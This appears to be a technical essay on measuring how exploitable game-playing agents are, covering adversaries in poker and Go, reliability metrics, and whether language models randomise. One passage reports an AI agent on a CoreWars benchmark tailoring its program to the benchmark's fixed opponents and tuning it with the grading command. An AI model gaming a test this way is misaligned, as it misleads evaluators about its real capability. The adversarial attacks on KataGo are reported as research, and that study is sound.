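Self-play can cycle when information is hidden, so many researchers had assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning would fail in these games and had instead adapted algorithms from game theory to neural networks. NFSP has each player learn a best response to the opponents' average past play. PSRO builds up a collection of strategies, finds an equilibrium among them and adds a best response to it. ESCHER is a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, and R-NaD changes the rewards during training to damp the cycles. The other methods compared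 were PPO, PPG and MMD, which are general-purpose *policy gradient* methods. They make a network more likely to choose actions that earned more than expected, limit the size of each change and give a bonus for keeping play random.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method and game, with three random starts per setting, for a total of 5,250 training runs. They then retrained the five best settings for each method and game with ten new random starts per setting, which added 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the study used over 345,000 hours of processor time. None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general-purpose policy gradient methods. ESCHER was never competitive and PSRO rarely was, while NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse.

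One likely reason for the earlier poor results is that the bonus for randomness was too small. The policy gradient methods did best on average with the bonus set between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. In the High/Low game, a larger bonus would discourage the program from jumping between never bluffing and always bluffing.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of the five games are much alike, that the comparison included only one method from each family of specialised methods, and that all the methods seemed likely to improve with training beyond 10 million steps. The comparison also covers only methods that use neural networks, although table-based methods are still far harder to exploit in games small enough to store as a table. A table-based version of regret minimisation reached an exploitability below 0.001 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe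 after 512 passes through the game. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of MMD on the same game, its approximate exploitability was about 0.14.

### Estimates as lower bounds

When exploitability can't be calculated exactly, an analyst can have some adversary τ play the target and use the target's loss relative to the game value, *v*₁ − *u*₁(σ₁, τ), as an estimate. No opponent can make this loss larger than the target's exploitability, so only sampling error can make the estimate too high. But the estimate can be too low by any amount, and can even be negative. For example, if player 1 in the High/Low game bluffs with half of the Low cards and the adversary calls half the time, player 1 earns 3/8 of a chip per hand, which is more than the game value. The estimate is then −1/24, although player 1's exploitability is 1/12.

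If the analyst doesn't know the game value, the usual solution is to have the adversary play both seats equally often. The two game values then cancel, as they do in NashConv, leaving the adversary's average winnings.

### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an adversary for no-limit hold'em that needs no training. It tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 two-card hands the target might hold. All hands that don't conflict with the adversary's own cards start out equally likely. Each time the target acts, the program multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the target would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the target raises with nearly all its strong hands and few of its weak ones, a raise makes the strong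 hands more likely.

To choose an action, the program looks one move ahead. It assumes that the target may fold immediately, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end. Let *P* be the number of chips in the pot and *q* the number needed to call. The program deals out all possible remaining cards to find *W*, its chance of winning against the hands the target may hold. Relative to folding, which counts as zero, a call is worth

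$$W P-(1-W)\,q.$$

For a raise of *a* chips, the program looks up the probability *F* that the target will fold, removes the hands that would fold and recalculates its chance of winning as *W*′. The raise is then worth

$$F P+(1-F)\big[W'(P+a)-(1-W')(q+a)\big].$$

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, there is nothing to call and the program has a 40 percent chance of winning, so checking is worth 40 chips. If it bets 100, the target will fold half the time, and the program has a 25 percent chance of beating the hands that stay in. The bet is worth 37.5 chips, so the program checks. If the target folded 60 percent of the time and the 25 percent chance stayed the same, the bet would be worth 50 chips and the program would bluff.

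This adversary does what a skilled human player tries to do, but with perfect knowledge of the target's habits. It also judges its cards precisely, whereas the poker programs of the time treated similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. They also tested a fifth program that distinguishes every hand but plans for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The table shows the adversary's winnings in mbb/g. In the "from round three" columns, the adversary had to check or call during the first two of the four betting rounds.

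| Target | Fold or call only, all rounds | Four actions, from round three | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, from round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program with all hands distinct | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

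A program that folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g. Each competition program lost more than four times that much to its most successful adversary, although less than 24 mbb/g separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches against one another.

The winnings of local best response depend heavily on the restrictions placed on it. Extra options can make it do worse because it acts on a crude forecast, whereas a true best response can ignore options that don't help. Against Slumbot, local best response won 763 mbb/g when it could bet from the start and 3,763 when it had to wait. The same thing happens against a target that always calls. The best plan against that target is to wait for the last card and bet everything on hands with a better than even chance of winning. That plan bets on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average of 50 big blinds per hand with the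 competition's stack of 200. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, even if later cards could still ruin the hand, and wins 34 big blinds per hand. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until round three, it won 49.

The figures in the bottom row all describe the same strategy. When the adversary is limited to the four planned actions, an exact best response wins 90 mbb/g from this program, while local best response loses 536. When local best response may bet other amounts, it wins 2,403. The program has to treat an unfamiliar bet as if it were one of the planned sizes, and an adversary can choose bets for which this works badly. Tests limited to the four planned actions, even exact ones, would therefore have made the program look fairly safe.

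### Learning the best response

Local best response works in poker because checking and calling to the end is a reasonable forecast of how a hand will play out. Other games have no such obvious forecast. Timbers and colleagues replaced the forecast with a neural network and the one-move search with a deeper one. They called this method ISMCTS-BR, short for "information set Monte Carlo tree search best response".

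Each time the adversary has to move, ISMCTS-BR simulates many possible continuations. It begins each simulation by drawing a hidden state, such as a set of opposing cards, with the probability implied by the target's strategy and its actions so far. It then plays the game forward, drawing the target's moves from the target's own strategy. For the adversary, it favors moves that have done well in earlier simulations, that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position new to the search, it uses the network to estimate how much the adversary can expect to win from there. It then updates its running averages and starts another simulation. After the last simulation, it chooses a move based on how often it tried each one.

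The network learns from the adversary's games against the target. One part learns to predict the final result and another the moves the search will favour, so later searches start from better guesses. The search keeps its averages for each information set rather than each hidden state, so the adversary cannot play as if it could see the target's cards.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Against uniformly random play, the adversary won 98 percent of the maximum possible amount in Leduc Hold'em and between 95 and 97 percent in three small versions of the card game Goofspiel. They also created targets with sensible but flawed strategies by stopping a regret-minimising algorithm after ten rounds. Against these targets, in seven small games, the adversary won between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of what an exact best response would have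 won. In limit hold'em against random play, the adversary reached about 90 percent and local best response about 65 percent. Local best response did slightly better against a target that always calls, because its forecast is then exactly right.

Results in large games are harder to judge. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/g from a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016 using four actions. Local best response won less than that from the original Slumbot when it could bet in every round, but it won 4,020 mbb/g, more than three times as much as ISMCTS-BR, when it had to wait until round three to bet. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so the higher one is more informative, provided the reconstruction plays like the original.

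In Go, the targets were two AlphaZero-style programs, which learn the game by self-play and search ahead before each move. An adversary trained directly against the full programs won roughly 20 percent of its games against one and 40 percent against the other. Timbers and colleagues then started training a new adversary against a weakened target that ran only one simulation per move, and raised the number in stages to the full 800. This adversary won about 90 percent of its games. Only the adversary's training had changed, not the target's full-strength strategy.

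This method takes far more computing than an exact calculation, where one is possible. In Leduc Hold'em, an early version took 150 seconds, while the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds. The later experiments each used about 128 specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network.

### Testing Solly at Liar's Poker

A simpler adversary can be enough if the game is small. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent named Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In their reduced version, each player holds three secret digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. Players make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, until everyone else challenges the last bid. The bidder may then raise it once more. If the final bid is correct, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent, and otherwise pays one unit to each.

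Solly learned by self-play using R-NaD. Dewey and colleagues tested it by freezing its strategy at various stages of training and training adversaries against each frozen version. The adversaries were deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to predict how much each action will earn and take the action with the highest prediction. Unlike local best response, they learned only from playing and had no access to Solly's probabilities. Each trained for a million steps in one fixed seat, and in the three-player game copies of Solly filled the other two seats. Every 5,000 steps, Dewey and colleagues switched off the adversary's random exploration and had it play 1,000 rounds. The adversary's score was its average over the last ten of these checks.

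The three-player adversaries won about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against the more advanced versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would score 2. Dewey and colleagues found no material difference between the three seats for versions trained for at least 5 million steps, so Solly has no obvious weak position. In the two-player game, an adversary won 56 percent of 1,000 hands, or about 0.12 units per hand with a standard error of 0.03.

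The adversary wins the 0.25 units, and the two copies of Solly share the loss, so each loses about 0.125 per round on average. Like NashConv, the test lets only one player depart from Solly's strategy, so it doesn't cover two opponents who both adapt.

Dewey and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds. An adversary with hidden layers four times as large and bigger training batches won no more, so network size was probably not the obstacle. More practice or a different learning method might still have helped. They report that Solly trained on billions of hands, while its adversaries trained for a million steps each.

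### When the adversary wins nothing

An adversary that reliably beats the target proves that the target is exploitable, no matter how the analyst found the adversary or whether a better one exists. The analyst can publish the adversary, and anyone with access to the target can then repeat the result.

An adversary that fails is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. In an early version of their study, Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries against a chess agent at different stages of its training. They found an exploit for the agent after 50,000 training steps, but none after 100,000 or more. The agent was still far from perfect, since even with search it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. The adversary failed because it never won a game and so had no wins to learn from. The staged training that later improved the results in Go is one way around this problem.

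Improving a single method can also change the estimate substantially. In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues' early adversary won 69 percent of the possible amount from a target that always calls, while the published version won 97 percent. If the target had been a program of unknown exploitability, researchers could not have told from the first result that it missed almost a third of the exploitability.

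For the same reason, two estimates don't reliably show which of two agents is safer. The adversary that won 20 percent of its games against one Go program and 40 percent against the other may just have been harder to train against the first. A ranking is more convincing if several different adversaries produce it, or if the same estimation method comes close to the exact values on similar but smaller games.

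### What to report with an estimate

A low estimate can come from a strong target or from a search that stopped too early. Readers can only tell the difference if the analyst describes the search.

The description should start with the target and the adversary's access to it. The target must be the version that opponents will meet. Solly, for example, never plays an action to which its network gives a probability below 3 percent, so the network's raw output is a slightly different strategy. Local best response and ISMCTS-BR use the target's action probabilities, while Solly's adversaries saw only its moves. In an intermediate case, a program reveals only the action it picks, but the analyst can estimate its probabilities by querying it repeatedly. Lisý and Bowling add that the action it plays in the game must come from a separate draw, or the adversary would learn something that a real opponent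 could not. An estimate made with limited access is still a valid lower bound, but a low result is less reassuring if future opponents may know more.

The training budget covers the number of games or steps, the computing power and the effort spent choosing settings. A graph of the adversary's winnings over time is more useful than the final number alone. If the winnings were still rising when training stopped, the estimate is probably too low. The graph also shows how hard the weakness was to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc Hold'em strategies with nearly the same exploitability, one produced by a few rounds of regret minimisation (1.01) and one that always folds (1). Their adversary took noticeably longer to exploit the first, which is more complex.

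Training starts from random numbers, and an unlucky start can ruin it. In Dark Hex, Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO reached an equilibrium from some starts but not others, with identical settings. Training an adversary can fail in the same way, so analysts should repeat it from several starts and report the result of every run. The strongest adversary provides the estimate, and the spread among the others suggests how much depended on luck. Martin and Sandholm train a group of candidate adversaries together. They found that a candidate that is always ahead can stop the rest from learning, so they let every candidate improve but give the better ones more weight.

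If an analyst picks the strongest of several adversaries and measures its winnings on the same games, the estimate will be biased upward. Suppose twenty adversaries each break even on average, and each plays 1,000 games with a standard deviation of 1 unit per game. The luckiest will appear to win about 0.06 units per game. To avoid this bias, the analyst should choose the adversary on one set of games and measure its winnings on another, whose deals and random draws played no part in training or selection. The report should give the number of games in the second set and a margin of error. Lisý and Bowling's adversary won 3,302 mbb/g from Act1 with a margin of 122, so they claimed only that the exploitability of every competition program was above 3,180.

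Finally, the analyst should show that the adversary can find known weaknesses. Targets that always call or play at random are a start, and Timbers and colleagues found them particularly helpful while developing their method, but they are easy to beat. A more demanding test is to plant a flaw in the actual target, calculate how much an opponent can gain from it, and train the adversary again without any hint of where the flaw is.

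An equilibrium player in the High/Low game might stop bluffing on one hand in fifty, after some signal that both players can see. An opponent who folds to every bet on those hands gains 1/3 of a chip each time, or 1/150 of a chip per hand overall. Detecting a gain of that size at twice the standard error would take about 80,000 hands. With 10,000 held-out hands, an analyst could easily miss the flaw even if the adversary had learned to exploit it perfectly. Planting flaws of different sizes shows how small a weakness the whole procedure can detect. The flaws should also differ in kind, since an adversary that finds a missing bluff may still miss a trap that takes ten moves to set up.

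## Why a good average score can hide a weakness

Most comparisons between agents use an *average score*, the mean result over a fixed set of opponents or tasks. Tournaments and benchmarks both work this way. The average is cheap to measure, and it tells an owner how the agent will do if future opponents resemble the ones in the test. But an agent with an excellent average can still lose heavily to someone who looks for its weak spot. The argument for this has four premises:

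1. An average weights each opponent by how often it appears in the test.
2. Test opponents tend to resemble the ones the agent trained against.
3. Strength is not transitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.
4. An adversary can steer play into a situation that ordinary opponents rarely reach.

The claim about weights is simple arithmetic. The other three are claims about real agents, and evidence could count against them.

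### What an average counts

Suppose a test contains opponents τ₁ to τₘ, and opponent τⱼ supplies a share *w*ⱼ of the games. The average score of player 1's strategy σ₁ is then

$$A(\sigma_1)=\sum_j w_j\,u_1(\sigma_1,\tau_j)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=v_1-\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1).$$

Like a result against a single opponent, an average score *A* gives only a lower bound of *v*₁ − *A* on exploitability. If an opponent wins 1 unit per game from the agent but plays in only 1 percent of the games, the average is just 0.01 lower than if the agent had broken even against that opponent. An opponent missing from the test doesn't lower the average.

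Rankings also depend on how much weight each opponent gets in the average. In the High/Low game, the player who never bluffs outscores the equilibrium player if more than two-thirds of the opponents always call and the rest always fold.

A program's score can depend heavily on its opponents. Li and colleagues used language models to evolve game-playing programs, and one of them ranked first in each of four groups of games, more than 400 games in all, against 15 established search methods. But against dedicated engines on their easiest settings, the evolved programs scored at most 7 percent in chess and 10 percent in Go on a nine-by-nine board. The ranking compared only general-purpose search methods, so it didn't measure how far they all were from a specialized engine.

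### Poker programs with nearly equal results

The clearest evidence from a game with hidden information comes from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Nobody knew the exact exploitability of any serious entry until Johanson and colleagues found a faster way to calculate a best response. They applied their method to seven programs that had played two-player limit hold'em, which took just over a day per program on 72 processors.

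The competition's "total bankroll" division ranked these programs by their total winnings against all the other entrants, while its "instant run-off" division repeatedly removed the weakest remaining entrant. The placings below come from the University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010), which also entered the Hyperborean programs. Johanson and colleagues used Rockhopper as the common opponent because it won the run-off.

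| Program | Placing | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3rd, run-off | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 2nd, bankroll | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2nd, run-off | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1st, run-off | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | outside the top three | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | 1st, bankroll | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | outside the top three | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

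Among the top three programs in the run-off, the winner was the most exploitable and the third-placed program the least. Five of the seven programs scored within 9 mbb/g of one another against Rockhopper, but the most exploitable of those five could lose three times as much as the least exploitable. For comparison, a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/g. The no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling later tested with local best response had similarly close match results but were far more exploitable.

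The match results were still informative, since GS6.IRO and Littlerock, which both lost clearly to Rockhopper, were among the more exploitable programs. A heavy loss to any opponent is evidence of a weakness, but a narrow result gives little indication of how large a weakness might be.

PULPO was exploitable by design. The other programs in the table tried to approximate an equilibrium, but PULPO always took the same action in the same situation, accepting the risk to win more from weak opponents. It won the division that rewarded this. Its developer could fairly object that no best response entered the competition, so no opponent actually won the 399 mbb/g from PULPO. Johanson and colleagues partly agree, because they think an adversary who didn't know a program's full strategy in advance would be unlikely to win even the 135 mbb/g available from the least exploitable entry.

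Whether the objection holds depends on how often the agent faces an informed adversary. PULPO was 258 mbb/g more exploitable than Hyperborean.TBR. Suppose its style earned 20 mbb/g more than Hyperborean's from ordinary opponents. PULPO would then be the better choice as long as fewer than about 7 percent of hands were against a best response. That may be a safe assumption in an annual competition among strangers, but it is less safe for an agent on general sale, because an adversary can study it in private.

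### Training against an opponent with the same blind spots

Poker developers usually approximated an equilibrium in a smaller model of hold'em that treats similar hands as identical. In this model, neither the program nor its opponent can distinguish those hands, so training removes only the weaknesses that an opponent with the same limitation could exploit.

Johanson and colleagues measured exploitability in the full game over billions of rounds of training, using two models of the game of equal size. It fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. Exploitability within the model kept falling, so developers who watched only that measure would have seen steady progress. The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training material while getting worse on other material.

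A more detailed model doesn't always make a strategy less exploitable. An equilibrium of the model protects only against opponents who fit in the model, and its losses to anyone else can go up or down when the model changes. In 2009, Waugh and three colleagues found examples in toy poker games where a strictly finer model produced a much more exploitable strategy. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same problem in hold'em and didn't find it. With each of four ways of grouping hands, larger models gave lower exploitability, with diminishing returns. The Alberta group's programs also became steadily less exploitable between 2007 and 2010. Training for too long on the same model, however, did harm in hold'em. In 2015, Bowling and three colleagues declared in *Science* that two-player limit hold'em was solved.

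Li and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026, in a system that never used exploitability as a training goal. Like the adversary ISMCTS-BR, their programs begin each simulated continuation by guessing the hidden cards or dice. The language models wrote a new routine for these guesses, which uses the opponent's earlier actions to infer what the opponent probably holds. At each stage, the system kept the game-specific routines that did best against that stage's fixed opponent.

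Replacing the standard guessing routine with the new one raised the evolved programs' exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 on Leduc Hold'em and from 0.47 to 0.57 on Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues explain that an adversary can mislead a program that reads meaning into its opponent's actions, for example by betting on weak hands the way most players bet on strong ones. The system selected its game-specific routines as a package, so the new guessing routine may not have contributed to the package's good results. Whether or not it did, the system kept a routine that made the programs easier to exploit, and the package still got good results.

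The system also evolved the general procedure that decides which continuations to simulate, again selecting it by results, but this procedure lowered exploitability in all three of the games where Li and colleagues calculated it. On Leduc Hold'em, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than a standard search method was with 1,000. Selection by match results can therefore improve the worst case as a side effect, but a developer would need to measure exploitability to know whether it had.

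### A Go program that loses to a bad player

The remaining evidence about game-playing programs comes from Go. Both players see the whole board, so the game doesn't involve bluffing, but it tests whether a very strong player can still have a large weakness.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. The adversary trained in a similar way, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it.

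Like Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained the adversary in stages. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved. As in KataGo's own training, the adversary's network also predicted details such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn something even from games it lost.

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computing budget. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead on points under the computer rules that KataGo used. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome is still open. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this protected version.

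A second adversary, trained against the protected program with 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. It won all 1,048 games against the protected network playing without search. It also beat the original program, even when KataGo examined thousands of positions before each move.

KataGo beats professionals and both adversaries beat KataGo, but human amateurs beat both adversaries. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this pattern. A better Go program would also beat KataGo, but that would show only that KataGo can be improved. An adversary that plays badly against everyone else must be winning because of a specific flaw in KataGo.

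A circle of this kind defeats any rating that gives each player a single number. The Elo system, used in chess and Go, predicts that a player rated *d* points above the opponent will score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game on average. The second adversary's 97.3 percent win rate against a searching KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Amateurs would then need a higher rating than the adversary, which would put them far above a program that beats professionals. Li and colleagues avoided Elo ratings for this reason. They used AlphaRank, a method that allows for circles by modelling how a population of players would keep switching to strategies that beat the current one. But AlphaRank can only rank the strategies someone has entered, and before this attack nobody had entered one like it.

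Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. The two findings may be compatible. The adversary is not a strong all-round player, so strong all-round players could still form a fairly consistent ranking among themselves. Tournaments between strong programs would then produce orderly results and miss the weakness, because they would never include the adversary.

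### Making a rare situation common

Suppose a certain position arises in one ordinary game in 10,000, and the agent always loses from it. This lowers the agent's average win rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, but an adversary who can force the position wins every game.

KataGo's handling of ring-shaped groups seems to be a weakness of this sort. In most of the games it lost to the second adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until late in the game, often until one move before the capture. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The adversary's win rate then fell steadily. The clear effect of such a small share of games suggests that ordinary self-play had hardly ever produced these positions.

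Other networks shared the weakness. Without further training, the second adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other programs stronger than any human. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently. A person could adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

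Even if an agent has never met a dangerous opponent, it may soon meet many, because the first person to find a weakness can teach it to everyone else. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attack. For about three years, the objection that the worst opponent may never appear would have looked correct. After the attack became public, other people used the ring method to beat several top programs, including FineArt, Sai, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

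### Whether stronger play removes the weakness

A stronger player should eventually outgrow a weakness that is just a gap in skill. Wang and colleagues strengthened the original, unprotected KataGo in the simplest way, by letting it examine more positions before each move.

| Positions examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
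| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Searching more positions clearly helped KataGo, although the last two rows include so few games that the difference between them could be chance. But the adversary still won most of its games even when KataGo was playing far better than any human.

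Targeted training looked more successful at first. By May 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for months, and the second adversary won none of its 50 games against a network released that month, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 percent more training, against the updated networks. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

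A developer who had tested the update only with the old adversary would have concluded that the problem was gone. A repaired agent needs to be tested with a newly trained adversary, because the old one was trained to exploit only the version before the repair. The repair did make the adversary need more computing for each gain in win rate, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing. All of these figures describe KataGo networks from May 2023 or earlier.

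The poker results give more support to the idea that progress removes weaknesses, because the Alberta group's programs became less exploitable as the group built larger models. But the developers were trying to approximate an equilibrium with each program, so they were already working on the worst case. KataGo, by contrast, learned to win games against itself, and it became far stronger than its human opponents while keeping a flaw that an amateur-level player could exploit.

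### What protection costs

Protecting an agent can lower its average score. Wang and colleagues tested whether the rule against early passing did this by playing the protected KataGo against the original. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with a search of 2,048 positions per move. Both results are more than two standard errors below an even score, so the rule probably weakens KataGo slightly, by about 30 Elo points, although Wang and colleagues describe the two versions as about equally strong. The rule also completely stopped an attack that had succeeded 99.9 percent of the time.

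Training a strategy to win more from weak opponents can also make it less exploitable. For a 2008 match against human players, the Alberta group wanted its program Polaris to play more aggressively, because aggressive play tends to win more from weak opponents. It trained some of Polaris's strategies on altered payoffs, such as wins that counted for 7 percent more than their true value. Johanson and colleagues found that the strategy trained with this bonus had an exploitability of 227 mbb/g, compared with 235 for the one trained on the true payoffs, although the developers had reason to expect the altered payoffs to increase exploitability. They suggest that the bonus covered up some of the errors caused by treating similar hands as identical.

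An agent that is far from an equilibrium, as every competition program in the 2010 table was, can become safer without giving up winnings. This is impossible for an agent at an exact equilibrium. A developer can also choose to trade safety for winnings, as PULPO's design shows. The size of the trade-off therefore has to be measured in each case.

### Benchmarks with fixed opponents

Language-model agents are usually tested on benchmarks rather than in tournaments, but a benchmark can also include fixed opponents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The task was to write a program for CoreWars, a game in which small programs try to disable each other inside a simulated memory. The benchmark was meant to measure whether an agent could design one robust program.

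The test played 100 consecutive rounds against each opponent, with no randomness, and let the program keep notes between rounds. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 recognised this structure and wrote a program that alternates between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, counts which one wins more often, and uses that one for the remaining rounds. The agent also tuned the program with the same command the benchmark would use to grade it.

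Shao and colleagues conclude that the program would do worse against other opponents, or in a test that erased its notes between rounds. They judged this from the record of one run and did not play the program against new opponents to check. Their conclusion is still plausible, because an opponent that changed its play after the early rounds, for instance, could leave the program committed to the wrong strategy.

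In the earlier cases, the similarity between training and testing was accidental. Here the agent could inspect the test and tailor its work to it, which makes a fixed set of opponents even less informative. Shao and colleagues recommend choosing opponents at random and clearing the stored notes. The average would then cover a wider range of opponents, but it could still hide a weakness against one of them.

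### Reliability checks without an adversary

Developers don't need to train an adversary to learn more about an agent than its accuracy shows. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper applies these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using one benchmark of general assistant tasks (GAIA) and one of simulated customer service (τ-bench).

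To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each of *T* tasks several times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p*ₜ of the runs on task *t*, its score is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2.$$

Suppose two agents each average 60 percent accuracy over five runs per task. One solves the same 60 percent of tasks every time and scores 1 for consistency. The other solves every task in three runs out of five and scores 0.04. The difference matters when the other party can try again. If an agent correctly refuses an improper refund four times out of five, a customer who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting it, assuming the attempts are independent.

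Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agent's tools fail at random. Most models still did well when tools failed, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Over two years, accuracy rose substantially across the models, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is further evidence that capability alone doesn't remove this kind of weakness.

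Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to their other measures, which are averages over changes made without regard to the agent's particular weaknesses. The researchers expressly exclude adversarial attacks.

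GPT-4o generated five rewordings of each task's instructions. Suppose an agent normally solves a task every time but always fails with one of the five rewordings. Its robustness on that task is 80 percent, but a customer who knows the bad wording can make it fail every time. Reporting the result for the worst wording would catch this case. But that result would still cover only five wordings, all written without seeing how the agent responded. An adversary could keep rewording the request until the agent failed.

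## Language models that play predictably

To play an unexploitable strategy in a game like High/Low, an agent must choose the right probabilities and then act with those probabilities. A language model can succeed at choosing them but fail to act on them. Suppose a model playing as player 1 correctly works out that it should bluff with one Low card in three. Whenever it holds a Low card, it might then reason that folding is the more likely action, and fold. It would never bluff, and its exploitability would be 1/3 of a chip per hand instead of zero.

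Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two abilities separately on six models. Three have open weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models played a game in which they had to find the right probabilities themselves. In another task, the instructions stated the probabilities and the models only had to follow them.

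### A game with one large prize

In asymmetric matching pennies, Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. In the table, *u* is a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, and *k* is a multiplier of 2, 4 or 8 on one of Row's prizes. The prizes were hypothetical.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
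|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row *ku*, Column *u* | Row *u*, Column 2*u* |
| Row plays Bottom | Row *u*, Column 2*u* | Row 2*u*, Column *u* |

If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns (2 − *p*)*u* from Left and (1 + *p*)*u* from Right. The two are equal when *p* is 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns

$$\text{Top: }[1+(k-1)q]\,u,\qquad \text{Bottom: }(2-q)\,u,$$

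which are equal when *q* is 1/*k*. In equilibrium, Row therefore earns (2 − 1/*k*)*u* and Column earns 1.5*u*.

Row should play Top half the time even when the multiplier grows, because Column's prizes stay the same. Only Column should adjust, by playing Left less often. A model that plays Top more as the prize grows is following its own payoff and ignoring its opponent's incentives.

Foster presented each version of the game in 12 ways, using three pairs of letters to name the actions, swapping the letters and reversing the order of the options. Each decision took place in a new conversation. The prompt described a one-time choice against another participant and didn't mention equilibrium or randomising. Each open-weight model gave 40 replies per prompt and each commercial model gave 10.

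When the models reasoned in writing before answering, all six favored the large prize, playing Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies with a multiplier of 8. People played Top 96 percent of the time in the 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt from which Foster took the game.

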